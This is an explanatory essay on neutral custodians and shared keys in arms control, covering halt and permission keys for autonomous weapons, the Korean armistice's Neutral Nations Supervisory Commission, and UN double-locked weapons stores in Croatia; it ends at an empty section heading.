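# Neutral custodians and third-party-held keys in military verification and ceasefires

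## What does it mean for an outsider to hold a key?

A neutral custodian is an outsider who holds an object, a record or a power for two parties that do not trust each other. Rival states and armed groups have often used them. After the Korean War, foreign inspectors watched ports on both sides of the armistice line. International inspectors put seals on nuclear material, and UN peacekeepers have kept one of the two keys to an armed group's weapons store. In Bosnia in the 1990s, NATO aircraft could not strike until UN officials agreed.

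Autonomous weapons may create a new use for the old idea of a key held by an outsider. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines them as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. If two rivals field them, the weapons may react to each other faster than the two governments can talk. Both governments might then want a way to stop the weapons on both sides at once. Someone would have to hold the key to that shutdown, and neither government will want the other to hold it.

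### Why a shared stop needs a holder

Much of the worry comes from an analogy with the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 percent within minutes, erasing about $1 trillion in market value. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay by an army officer, a mathematician and a lecturer in military ethics, presents the episode as a warning to armed forces. Trading programs passed falling contracts rapidly back and forth. Each sale made sense for the seller, but together they caused a crash, which human investors made worse by selling too. American exchanges already had "circuit breakers", rules that suspend all trading when an index moves too fast, and after 2010 they added breakers for single shares.

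Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* made this comparison in 2018, calling the military version a "flash war" and noting that battlefields have no circuit breakers. A 2021 report from the think tank CNAS added that if combat moves too fast for the people in charge, they may lose control over escalation and find the war harder to stop.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a stock-market circuit breaker works because the exchange trips it, not the traders. A battlefield has no equivalent of the exchange, so the essay proposes a treaty that would build an automatic breaker into every autonomous weapon. The breaker would trip when some measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants, fronts or types of weapon, rose too quickly. This seems to shift the problem more than solve it, because someone still has to count the combatants, both sides have to believe the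 count, and someone has to check that the breaker is still in the weapon. The essay's precedent, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is itself an outside inspectorate.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) tells a fictional story of a "2030 Flash War" in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. Each side's command systems treat the other's precautions as preparations for attack, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. The story is an illustration, not evidence of how likely such a war is. Despite the name, two days leave plenty of time for a telephone call, and diplomacy fails in the story because both states put quick response first. The claim that machines act too fast for governments to talk is strongest for the opening minutes of a clash, which is when a shared stop would have to work.

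Real swarms are still small, and people remain closely involved in running them. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a Ukrainian system, Pasika, whose drones fly themselves to an area and circle there in radio contact with one another until an operator identifies targets and sends them to attack. Another Ukrainian firm, Swarmer, used one scout and two bombers under a single operator in its first reported success, and says it has tested swarms of up to 25. As of August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons in battle, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), although Human Rights Watch and its partner organizations wrote in November of growing reports of deployment. Fighting between rival swarms without human involvement has been predicted, but no one has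 shown that it has happened.

International law does not yet provide for a shared stop on autonomous weapons, so two rivals that wanted one would have to arrange it themselves. States have discussed these weapons for over a decade under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 its parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that they left open whether it will be binding.

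### Neutrality and consent

A custodian is "neutral" here if both sides accept it as working for neither of them. The parties make this judgment and can withdraw it. A country that has stayed out of every war for a century is not neutral in this sense if one of the rivals thinks it favors one side.

Such acceptance is scarce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with computer chips. States that want to limit how they train AI systems would ideally let a trusted third party inspect and report only whether everyone had complied. Petrie and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust to do this, and they propose a tamper-proof device on each chip instead. A custodian between two rivals needs the trust of only two governments, rather than all major powers,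 but those two have the most reason to suspect everybody.

Host consent is the permission of the state or armed group on whose territory the outsider works. UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* lists it first of three principles, ahead of impartiality and the limits on force, because acceptance by the parties gives a mission the political and physical freedom to act. A mission without it risks becoming a party to the conflict. UN training material (2024) warns that if the government has consented but its armed opponents have not, the UN may appear to prop up an illegitimate regime. Sebastián and Gorur's *U.N. Peacekeeping & Host State Consent* ranks the absence of genuine host-state consent among the greatest threats to modern missions.

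Consent matters just as much for a key that works by radio. The custodian may never enter either country, but it still depends on each owner to keep the receiver in the weapon and leave the agreed software unchanged.

### Five powers

An outsider may be given anything from the right to observe to the right to command. It helps to distinguish five powers, ordered roughly by how much the owner of the weapons puts at risk.

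The mildest role for an outsider is to observe and report. This puts the owner's secrets at risk, because an inspector who comes to count crates also sees the rest of the harbor.

To attest is to vouch that nobody has touched something since the last check. The usual tool is a seal, which shows whether someone has opened a container or room but does not prevent it. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes a seal as a "tamper indicating device", and IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 of them in 2021. The owner of the sealed property risks an awkward finding, possibly through no fault of its own, because seals also break by accident.

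An outsider can also hold the asset itself. In this arrangement, called escrow, the owner places an object or a piece of information with a custodian, who releases it only on agreed conditions. A double lock is a halfway form in which weapons stay in the owner's store behind two locks, one of which the outsider controls. The owner risks not being able to retrieve its property when it wants it.

A key can also give an outsider the power to block. Under a dual key, two holders must consent before anyone uses a weapon or a force, so either can prevent its use by refusing. The owner therefore risks being denied permission to shoot when it needs to.

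The last power is to stop weapons already in combat. The owner risks having its weapons cease firing under attack because an outsider ordered it.

| Power | What the owner risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To observe | Its secrets | Foreign inspectors watch ports in North and South Korea after the 1953 armistice |
| To attest that nothing was touched | A finding against it | A nuclear inspector checks that the seal on a container is unbroken |
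| To hold an asset | The use of the asset | UN peacekeepers control one of two locks on an armed group's weapons store |
| To block an action | The ability to act when it must | UN officials have to agree before NATO aircraft strike in Bosnia |
| To order a stop | Its defense in the middle of a fight | A stock exchange suspends trading in a falling share (a civilian case) |

The ranking is most reliable when every row concerns the same weapon. If the weapons differ, a government may well object more to an inspector in a secret laboratory than to a UN padlock on a shed of old rifles.

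### Permission keys and halt keys

The last two rows of the table describe keys that a custodian uses in opposite ways. An action cannot begin without a permission key, so the holder can block the action by doing nothing. A halt key is a secret or a device that lets its holder order the weapons of both sides to stop attacking, so the holder has to act in time.

An invented case shows the difference. States A and B both patrol a narrow strait with swarms of armed drones, and each swarm may return fire without human approval. The two governments have agreed that a custodian can order both swarms to stop. The drones then stay in the air with their sensors on but release no weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants the same for its breaker, so that commanders can still see during the pause. A drone from A strikes a patrol boat from B, perhaps by accident, and B's swarm opens fire.

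If the custodian had held a permission key, B's swarm could not have fired until the custodian agreed. The swarm would have held its fire even if the custodian was asleep, undecided or cut off. The drawback is that a state really under attack could not use its drones while it waited for an answer.

If the custodian of a halt key is asleep, the shooting continues. The custodian has to notice the clash, judge that it warrants a stop, issue the order and get it through to drones that may be flying amid radio jamming, and the drones have to obey. All of this must take less time than the swarms need to do the damage. If they can destroy each other in ninety seconds and the duty officer needs two minutes to be sure of what he is seeing, even a well-built key cannot stop them in time.

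The two keys also allow different kinds of cheating. Under a permission key, A can gain an advantage by jamming B's link to the custodian, because B's drones cannot fire without receiving permission. Under a halt key, A can gain an advantage by preventing its own drones from receiving the halt signal, so that they keep fighting after B's stop.

A halt key can fail in two ways. A false halt is a stop order that is forged, mistaken or issued to help one side. A failed halt is a needed stop order that the custodian does not issue, or that the weapons do not receive or carry out. Even a genuine, timely halt may favor one side, since a stop that comes after one side's first strike and before the other's reply leaves the attacker ahead. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that its breaker could favor an aggressor who stays below the trigger, and accepts short-term tactical defeats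 for the defender in order to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. A party that expects to be the defender may not accept that trade-off.

Mixed forms are possible. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would run certain computations only with an unexpired license. In the strait, a license that expired every few minutes would let the custodian stop both swarms by declining to renew it. This arrangement would have the same strength as the permission key and the same weakness, because anyone who could jam the renewal signal could disarm the other side.

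### Keys and signatures

In the strait, the "key" would be a number. A computer can generate two very large, mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-made private key from the matching public key.

The pair makes a digital signature possible. The custodian feeds the text of an order and the private key into a calculation, which produces another number, the signature. Anyone with the text, the signature and the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed or if the signature was made with a different private key. Each drone therefore needs to carry only the public key. An enemy who recovers a drone from the water and takes it apart can learn to recognize a genuine halt order but not to forge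 one.

A valid signature shows that the order came from someone with the private key and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that the custodian was right or free from threats, or that the order is new. A halt order recorded last month would still pass the check, so the signed text needs to include a date or serial number.

If one holder has the whole private key, a thief has to steal only that key. A threshold signature spreads the risk by giving each of *n* holders a share of the key and requiring at least *k* of them to take part for a signature to be valid. The drones still check the signature against one public key. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for their chips, where a change of rules would need the signatures of some key states or of a large majority.

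With a fixed number of holders, raising the threshold *k* makes a halt harder to forge but easier to prevent. To forge a halt, an attacker must control *k* shares. To prevent one, it must silence *n* − *k* + 1 holders, so that fewer than *k* remain. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three to forge a halt and three to prevent one. With a threshold of five, a forger needs all five, but a single holder who is bribed, jammed or absent is enough to prevent a halt. A and B could make both attacks harder by adding two holders. With seven holders and a threshold of four, it takes four to forge a halt and four to prevent one. However, A and B would have to agree on more governments to act as holders, and more people would have to be woken to order a halt. No choice of *k* or *n* can stop a drone whose owner has secretly removed the receiver.

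## Why did Korea's neutral inspectors lose their access?

The Korean War stopped on July 27, 1953, with an armistice but no peace treaty. The armistice was an agreement between the commander of the UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, and the commanders of the North Korean army and the Chinese troops in Korea. Either side could have used the pause to rearm, so the armistice created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to watch what came into the country. The commission could only observe and report, yet it lost almost all of its access within three years.

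### What the inspectors had to check

The armistice text, as reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), limited both troops and weapons. Paragraph 13(c) barred both sides from bringing in reinforcements but allowed them to replace departing soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month. Under paragraph 13(d), they could bring in combat aircraft, armored vehicles, weapons and ammunition only to replace what they had lost, worn out or used up, piece for piece, with items "of the same effectiveness and the same type".

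These men and weapons had to pass through ten "ports of entry", five on each side, which included inland towns as well as harbors. Each side had to report its troop movements daily and account for every incoming shipment of weapons. The commission had twenty inspection teams to check these reports. Ten were fixed, one at each port, and ten mobile teams waited near the headquarters at Panmunjom, between the two armies, until somebody reported a violation elsewhere.

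No team was stationed at any other harbor or border crossing, so weapons arriving there would go unseen unless someone reported them. The inspectors also had to make sure that a new gun was no better than the one it replaced, but the text did not allow them to examine its secret design features.

*Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic papers, traces the weakness to the negotiations. The UN Command had wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. The northern negotiators refused, and in December 1951 offered inspection by neutral states at the ports of entry only. The UN Command accepted. The inspectors therefore got about as much access as the more secretive side was willing to grant.

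### Two neutrals for each side

The armistice defined neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". A state could therefore qualify even if it was allied with or sympathetic to one side, or if either side distrusted it.

The UN Command then proposed Sweden, Norway and Switzerland as neutrals, and the northern side proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as neutral. In May 1952 the two sides settled on two states each, dropping Norway and the Soviet Union.

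Poland and Czechoslovakia passed the test as fully as Switzerland did, although both were communist states in the Soviet bloc. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told his colleagues in August 1952, "We are the real neutrals, the others only satellites." He also saw that the nomination procedure compromised Switzerland, because it made the Swiss one side's neutrals. As Zala and colleagues recount, the Swiss government tried to correct this in April 1953 with a note telling Washington that Switzerland would act on behalf of both sides, not just the one that had nominated it.

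Each side accepted the commission as a whole because it had chosen half of the members, so it is doubtful that any member was neutral in the sense of being acceptable to both sides.

That arrangement shaped the voting rules. The commission had four members and no casting vote, and it could act only when equal numbers from each pair were present. This prevented either pair from deciding matters in the other's absence, but it also allowed either pair to stop the work by not attending.

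The inspection teams were split evenly too, with at least four officers each, half from each pair of countries. A report counted in full only if the whole team submitted it, and anything a single officer wrote was for information only. The commission passed its findings to a Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman, and had to settle violations by negotiation. A report of a suspicious shipment therefore had to go through three evenly divided bodies before anyone could officially declare a violation.

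A finding needed three of the four members' votes, as in a three-of-four threshold signature, and each side had two friendly members. This kept a false finding from passing unless a member broke ranks, but it also let either pair block a true one.

The Polish and Czechoslovak delegates coordinated their positions in advance and rarely moved from them. In its first six months, the commission could not agree on any joint report about shipments of war material. The Swiss wanted to judge each case on its merits, but whenever they abstained, the Poles and Czechoslovaks won the vote two to one. The Swiss therefore constantly sided with Sweden, and their diplomats complained that they looked like the advocate of one party.

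### The same four states with India in the chair

The armistice also provided for a second body, the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, made up of the same four states and India, which chaired it. The commission took custody of prisoners of war who did not want to go home, and Indian soldiers guarded the camps. Officials from the prisoners' own side were to have ninety days to talk to them, in sessions known as "explanations", after which the prisoners would be free to choose.

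The United Nations' *Reports of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission* (1954) show that all five members agreed on several questions and that some of their rulings went against the UN Command. For instance, when the UN Command objected to northern observers at the prisoner handover, the commission ruled unanimously that the text entitled both sides to send them.

India's vote decided matters when the commission's other four members split evenly. In September 1953 the Czechoslovak member moved to break up the organizations that prisoners had formed in the camps, which he and his Polish colleague accused of terrorizing men who wanted to go home. The Swedish and Swiss members disagreed. India sympathized with the aim but argued that it had too few soldiers to carry it out, and the motion failed. Later that month the commission decided, again over Polish and Czechoslovak opposition, to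 make do for the time being with the existing facilities for explanations in the southern camp.

In December a different majority adopted the commission's interim report by three votes to none. Sweden and Switzerland abstained and wrote a separate report, and they also dissented from the conclusions of the final report in February 1954. The fifth member therefore did break deadlocks, and it did not always side with the same pair.

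But a majority could not make the two armies cooperate. The commission soon changed its mind about the facilities and asked the UN Command to build new ones on another site. The UN Command estimated that the last part of the work would take thirty days, and the northern side said it could do the job in four. The UN Command finished on October 14, more than a month after the commission had begun to take in prisoners. United Nations records also show that the UN Command protested against the commission's rules for the explanations and declined to issue the commission's draft statement to the prisoners.

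The Indian force guarding the prisoners could secure the camp perimeter but had little control over what happened inside. It received 22,604 prisoners from the UN Command and 359 from the northern side. It had 1,524 riflemen on September 20 and never more than 2,818. Even at that peak, guard duty required 2,694 riflemen if each was to have every other night off, which left 124 in reserve. Many prisoners had arrived under leaders who opposed repatriation, and a man who wanted to go home had to ask in secret and in fear for his life. About 110 had done so by early October. An annex gives details of nine suspected murders in the southern camp.

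While the Repatriation Commission held the prisoners, an army that disliked a ruling could protest or delay, but it could not shut the commission out. The Supervisory Commission's port inspectors lacked this protection because their commission held nothing and worked on ground that the two armies controlled.

### Hosts on both sides

The armistice obliged both commanders to protect the port inspectors and to let them move freely, but only along main routes that the two sides had agreed on. It also required the host to supply drivers, interpreters and radio operators as needed. Unless the commission brought its own staff, an officer at a northern port might travel in a North Korean car, question people through a North Korean interpreter and report over a North Korean line.

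Zala and colleagues write that North Korea allowed no investigations at its ports from February 1954 onward. In April the UN Command formally accused the northern side of obstructing the commission, according to Dodis' *Dossier CH-BAR#E9500.188-01A#1992/37#11*, a file in the Swiss diplomatic archive. In July a Swiss officer reported that the teams' work in North Korea bordered on farce, according to a letter in Dodis' *Dossier CH-BAR#E2001E-01#1988/16#2723*.

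That date cannot mark the end of all inspection there. Fritz Real, who headed the Swiss delegation in 1956, describes teams in the North still checking shipments on the spot that year. But the northern side had announced these shipments beforehand, so the inspectors saw what their hosts had told them to expect. His account comes from *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), the final report he sent to his government in January 1957, which Swiss historians have since published.

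Real writes that by 1956 the worst restrictions on the inspectors were in the South, in the territory of the UN Command. The official reason was safety, since the UN Command wanted to avoid any incident between the teams and South Koreans. It had also handed over much of the work at the ports to South Korean military and civilian services, and inspection there had gradually come to a halt. The UN Command proposed that the teams inspect some cargo from a helicopter. Real accepted this as an exception but thought that conditions in the South were by then hardly compatible with the armistice. The Poles and Czechoslovaks almost never exploited this, probably because they wanted above all to keep the commission going.

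South Korea's hostility also had a legal side, because its government was not a party to the armistice, which the UN Command had made for its own side. A senior Swiss government lawyer warned that Swiss participation would not be legitimate without South Korea's consent, but his government had already decided to take part. The inspectors therefore worked in South Korean harbors with the foreign commander's consent but without South Korea's. Carl Stucki (1956), who led the Swiss delegation for part of 1955, reported in *Bericht von Minister Carl Stucki über seine Tätigkeit als Chef der Schweizerischen* that the commission could do no useful work worth mentioning. Among the causes, he named the unclear relations between the UN Command, the United States and South Korea.

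The South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, wanted the inspectors gone, and people around him threatened new demonstrations against the teams. American officers also had complaints. *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* (1954), published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, repeats the UN commander's complaint that the Czechs and Poles were exploiting their inspection duties, with serious consequences for his forces. He presumably meant spying, which is hard to rule out with any port inspector. Real noted that nearly all the incidents behind such accusations dated from before the autumn of 1955, when the commission had already reduced its fixed teams to six.

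### The check goes first, then the rule

By early 1955 the UN commander wanted to dissolve the commission and cancel paragraphs 13(c) and 13(d), unilaterally if necessary. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955) gives his reasons: North Korea would not let the teams work properly, modern weapons were entering the North in violation of the armistice, and South Korea was increasingly hostile to the commission's communist members. The Defense Department agreed with him. The State Department objected that the United States had negotiated the armistice as an agent of the UN, after consulting fifteen other governments, and could not cancel parts of it alone.

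To get around this, Washington considered whether Switzerland and Sweden could be persuaded to leave, which would give the UN commander grounds to remove the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors from South Korea. The telegram also asked him for a fully documented case on the communist violations that the government could publish.

Zala and colleagues suggest a further motive. The United States was considering strengthening its forces in South Korea in response to reports of a northern buildup. If it did so while the commission existed, the commission would have to record a violation by the UN Command. On this account, the inspectors were unwelcome partly because they might report accurately. The two motives are compatible, since a commander who believes his enemy is cheating has good reason to resent inspectors who can catch only his own side.

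Switzerland had hesitated to join the mission for fear of compromising its neutrality. It had wanted to end its expensive role for some time, but now felt it had to stay to prove that it was neutral. One side wanted it to leave, so withdrawing would have looked partisan.

On May 31, 1956, the UN Command's representative, General Gard, announced in the Military Armistice Commission that his side was provisionally suspending the rules that governed the inspectors' work in South Korea. On June 5, at Swiss urging, the neutral commission tried to mediate so that the teams would at least withdraw by agreement, but the two sides were too far apart. On the evening of June 8, Gard informed the neutral commission by letter that the suspension would take effect the next day and that the teams had to leave the three southern ports where they remained. After midnight, the commission's four members voted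 unanimously to end inspections at daybreak and recall every team, including those in the North.

Real protested at the manner of the expulsion, which he thought fell short of minimum international courtesy. The Poles and Czechoslovaks also disapproved. The Swedish member did not criticize it, on orders from his government.

In its report to the UN, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes, the UN Command defended the suspension as a "remedial step" by a party whose partner had broken the agreement. It was to last for as long as the communist side remained in default. Whether the suspension was lawful depended heavily on whether that side really had been smuggling in weapons. Real declined to judge, writing that the commission had no authority to settle the legal question. Although the commission had spent nearly three years checking weapons imports, he thought it probably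 lacked the evidence to decide whether the UN Command's grounds were sound.

The ban on new weapons was still in force at this stage, since the UN Command had suspended only the inspections. The commission stayed in Panmunjom and compiled statistics from both sides' daily reports, but it no longer had figures of its own to compare with them.

American officers kept demanding more modern forces for South Korea. Real warned that if the UN Command renounced paragraph 13(d) or quietly ignored it, the commission's work would become a farce, and staying would hardly be compatible with Swiss self-respect. Leaving at that moment would also be awkward, because it would give the northern side a public demonstration that the UN Command had broken the agreement. On June 21, 1957, five months after Real sent his report, the UN Command declared that it regarded paragraph 13(d) as void. It stopped reporting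 shipments of war material, and from then on both sides supplied figures only on troop movements. The Swiss stayed, and Petitpierre explained in 1959 that a withdrawal would have let communist propaganda use Switzerland and Sweden as star witnesses to a breach by the UN states.

The inspectors had already left when the UN Command dropped the limit, so it did not first have to shut out anyone measuring compliance.

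Real concluded that the monitoring system had failed and was bound to fail, for reasons he thought too well known to need listing. He held that Switzerland was not to blame, but he regretted that it had not proposed stronger inspection rules in the critical early period. The armistice allowed the commission to recommend amendments, and he believed the Swiss should have tried even with little hope of success. He was judging his own country's work, so his defense of Switzerland deserves some caution, but his regret is harder to dismiss as self-serving.

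The commission arguably deserves a milder verdict. The Swiss government argued in 1954 that the armistice could not have come about without it, because the two sides had been unable to agree on inspecting each other. If that is right, the commission helped end the war even though it did little inspecting. It also proved useful later in ways nobody had planned. In 1968, after North Korean patrol boats seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*, the heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations used their connections with the North to try to mediate between it and the United States. Zala and colleagues describe the commission of the late 1950s as ineffective but still useful.

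### The North's neutrals leave

The end of the Cold War upset the balance between the two pairs. Poland and Czechoslovakia, which the northern side had nominated, ceased to be communist and were no longer its friends. In March 1991 the UN Command made a South Korean general its senior member in the Military Armistice Commission. North Korea refused to recognize him, arguing that it had concluded the armistice with the UN forces and not with South Korea, and boycotted the commission from then on.

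North Korea then expelled the Czechoslovak delegation on April 10, 1993, after Czechoslovakia had split into two states at the start of the year. It expelled the Polish delegation on February 28, 1995. Both countries still met the armistice's definition of a neutral nation because neither had sent troops to the Korean War, but North Korea no longer regarded them as acceptable. Without the two northern nominees, the commission could no longer take valid decisions, and the Swiss and Swedish delegations went on meeting largely to show that it still existed.

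The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission still exists in 2026. The Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC* lists a permanent staff of five Swedish and five Swiss officers, compared with around 400 people from the four member countries in 1953. Two Polish officers join them for short periods about twice a year. The commission is in continuous contact with the UN Command and the American and South Korean forces but has no contact with the North.

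Its work has grown again in the past decade, but only in the South. Gerber (2026), in *SKV-Newsletter Nr. III/2026*, published by a Swiss association connected with the mission, lists four tasks for the officers: observing the UN Command's armistice work, including its investigations of suspected violations; observing and supporting training about the armistice; watching military exercises; and monitoring the rotation of American and other UN Command troops. The last task derives distantly from paragraph 13(c). The officers also accompany inspections of the South Korean divisions along the demarcation line and write independent reports. According to Gerber, the content of their recommendations on violations is reserved for the commander of the UN Command.

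This may well do some good. A South Korean unit that knows Swiss and Swedish officers are coming has a reason to keep forbidden weapons out of the demilitarized zone, and the officers' presence lends credibility to the UN Command's own investigations. But they now work as outside auditors of one side, at its invitation, and that side decides what happens to their advice. The *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*, issued by Poland, Sweden and Switzerland in Warsaw in April, credits the commission with building confidence on both sides of the line. North Korea's government does not speak to the commission, however, so it is hard to see how the commission builds much confidence there.

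### Sweden in NATO

Sweden joined NATO on March 7, 2024, according to *Sweden's role in NATO* from the Government Offices of Sweden. The United States, NATO's leading member, also leads the UN Command. World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland may need new partner in Korea* reported that Switzerland was ready to look for another partner if Sweden had to step down. It added that Sweden might be able to stay, because "neutral" here meant a country that had not taken part in international action with the United States.

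The armistice requires only that a neutral country's combatant forces took no part in the hostilities in Korea, and Sweden's did not. Sweden did help the southern side. According to the United Nations Command, a Swedish Red Cross hospital opened in Busan in 1950 and treated soldiers and civilians until 1957, with 1,124 Swedes serving there. Doctors are not combatant forces, so the negotiators could accept Sweden as neutral while its hospital was still treating the UN Command's wounded. Joining NATO seventy years later does not change Sweden's status under the armistice either. Poland has been in NATO since 1999 and still takes part in the supervisory commission.

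In practice, Sweden has continued in its role. It hosted the three members' annual consultations in April 2025, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Capital Level Consultations of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* (2025). Crown Princess Victoria visited the border that October, and *Swedish Delegation Visits the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom* (Liggio, 2025), by an American army photographer, still described Sweden as providing "third party oversight" of the armistice.

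NATO membership would matter more if North Korea ever wanted to deal with the commission again. Sweden has some standing in Pyongyang, where it opened the first Western embassy in 1975, and it represents American interests in North Korea, according to ISDP (2026), a policy institute in Stockholm. The North Korean government would have to decide whether that outweighs the alliance. Any two rivals considering Sweden or Switzerland as key-holders today would likewise apply their own test, not the one from 1953.

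## What happened when the UN helped lock up weapons?

The inspectors in Korea could look at weapons but had no control over them. UN missions in Croatia and Bosnia in the 1990s, and in Nepal from 2007, went further by helping to keep weapons locked up. The Croatian stores had two locks, one for the UN and one for the local authority. In Nepal each army kept the only key to its own containers, while the UN watched through a camera and had an alarm on every door.

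On paper, the Croatian system was stricter than the Nepalese one, because the owner needed the UN's cooperation to get its weapons out. But it lasted well under a year in most of the areas where the UN used it, while the Nepalese containers were still in use more than four years after the first weapons went in. The two conflicts differed in almost everything else as well, so the locks may not be the reason one system lasted longer.

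### Two locks in Croatia

When Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, Serbs made up about 12 percent of its population. Local Serb militias and the Yugoslav federal army took almost a third of the country in less than two months. A ceasefire in January 1992 allowed the UN to send a Protection Force. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* (Ekwall-Uebelhart, Raevsky and Potgieter, 1996), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how this force handled weapons.

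The UN followed a plan that Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, had negotiated on its behalf. The plan turned the main Serb-held regions of Croatia into protected areas, which the UN divided into Sectors East, West, North and South. The federal army was to leave Croatia. Local Serb units were to disband and give up their weapons, either to the departing army or to the UN for safekeeping. In return, UN troops would protect everyone in the areas from armed attack.

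The Yugoslav federal army passed many of its heavy weapons to the local Serb units before the UN took over. During 1992 these units put tanks, artillery, mortars and anti-aircraft weapons into the double-locked stores. A witness at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, called the arrangement a "so-called double key". The weapons still belonged to whoever had handed them in.

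This worked for some months. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues consider the end of ceasefire violations with tanks and artillery the force's main achievement of the period, although small-arms fire continued and new police and militia units with automatic rifles took over parts of the front line.

The plan did not settle who would govern the protected areas. Croatia expected the UN to return the areas to Croatian rule, while the Serb leaders expected the UN to protect them as they built their own state, the Republic of Serbian Krajina.

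On January 22, 1993, Croatian troops broke through the UN lines near Sector South. They wanted the Maslenica crossing, on the only road between central Croatia and the Dalmatian coast, and the Peruca dam and power station. The Serbs mobilized the same day and took heavy weapons out of the UN's stores. The Serbian Digest also dates the removals to soon after the attack began. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues cite an Austrian military journal that put the number of depots at about 200, but elsewhere they write only that the Serbs broke into "a number of" storage areas, so some may have stayed shut.

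### Why the UN's lock did not hold

The UN force had too few soldiers to defend the depots. It was to have 10,400 infantry across all four sectors. Even if all of them had only guarded depots, in three shifts, each of 200 depots would have had about 17 guards at a time. But the same soldiers also had to run checkpoints and patrols. They could use force only in self-defense. The Security Council widened that authority in Croatia on February 19, four weeks after the attack, but only to protect the force itself and its freedom of movement.

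More guards might not have solved the problem, because the Serbs had a strong reason to want their weapons back. They had given them up in return for a UN promise of protection, which the UN failed to keep. According to Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues, the Serbs blamed their casualties on their heavy weapons being in UN collection sites. To keep the weapons locked up, UN soldiers would have had to fight people who were retrieving them to resist an attack that the UN force had not stopped.

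Three days after the attack, the UN Security Council condemned the Croatian offensive in *Security Council resolution 802* (1993) and demanded that the Croatian army withdraw. It also demanded that the heavy weapons be returned to the UN immediately. This put the UN in an awkward position, because a Serb commander who obeyed at once would have disarmed while the attackers were still there.

Croatia made the opposite demand. Hansard (1993), the official record of the British parliament, shows that a minister said in February that President Tudjman would withdraw only if the Serbs first returned their heavy weapons to UN control and disbanded their militias. In April the two sides signed an agreement under which Croatia would withdraw, the Serbs would hand in their weapons, and 2,000 more UN troops would monitor compliance. The reinforcements did not arrive and the fighting went on. In September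 the Croatian army destroyed three Serb villages in an area called the Medak pocket, which made the Serbs even less willing to disarm. General Jean Cot, who later commanded the UN force, called the January offensive the force's "Trafalgar", meaning a disastrous defeat.

### The sector where the weapons stayed put

In Sector West the Serbs left their weapons in the stores. This was the only sector where both Serbs and Croats lived, and both had to make concessions. In June and July 1992 the two armies pulled their tanks and artillery back 30 kilometers from the sector's boundaries and all remaining troops back at least 5 kilometers, while the UN disarmed the local units. UN officials also took displaced people to visit their old villages and distributed aid through the civilian authorities on both sides, which gave those authorities a reason to cooperate.

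When news of the January attack arrived, the local Serb commanders moved their men to combat positions and considered taking their weapons back. General Zabala, the sector's Argentine commander, and Gerard Fischer, its head of civil affairs, spent a tense night persuading the Serbs that the UN would protect them. By then the Croats had heard of the Serb movements and sent their own troops forward, so the UN had to persuade them to pull back too.

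The lock may also have been different. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues describe the Sector West stores in two ways. Their chapter on Croatia says the stores were under a double lock like the others, while their chapter on the sector says the UN had exclusive control. If the second version is right, the weapons stayed where the UN's control was strongest. But the commanders gave up the idea before anyone tried to open a store, so the night was more a test of the UN's persuasion than of its locks.

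The study gives much of the credit to the sector commander's determination to protect people on both sides of the line. Zabala and Fischer both reviewed the text before publication, so it may be somewhat too favorable to them. They were also lucky that the fighting was relatively far away and that nobody attacked Sector West that winter, so they never had to keep their promise.

On May 1, 1995, just over 7,000 Croatian troops attacked the sector with tanks and artillery. The UN's three battalions there, with more than 2,000 men, did not resist. A Russian army newspaper reported that UN headquarters in Zagreb had ordered its troops off the main highway an hour before the attack, and Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues say other independent sources confirmed this. Some weapons and armed Serb soldiers had returned to the sector by then, but the Serbs' tanks and artillery were in storage under UN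 supervision. Because the attack was a surprise, the Serbs had no time to retrieve them and move them into position. The town of Okucani fell on the second day, and about 13,200 Serbs fled.

The weapons stores probably did not determine the outcome, since in August the Croatian army also overran Sectors North and South, where the Serbs had easy access to their weapons. But a Serb commander who had trusted the UN's assurances in 1993 had good reason to regret it.

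### Stores that the owner could open at will

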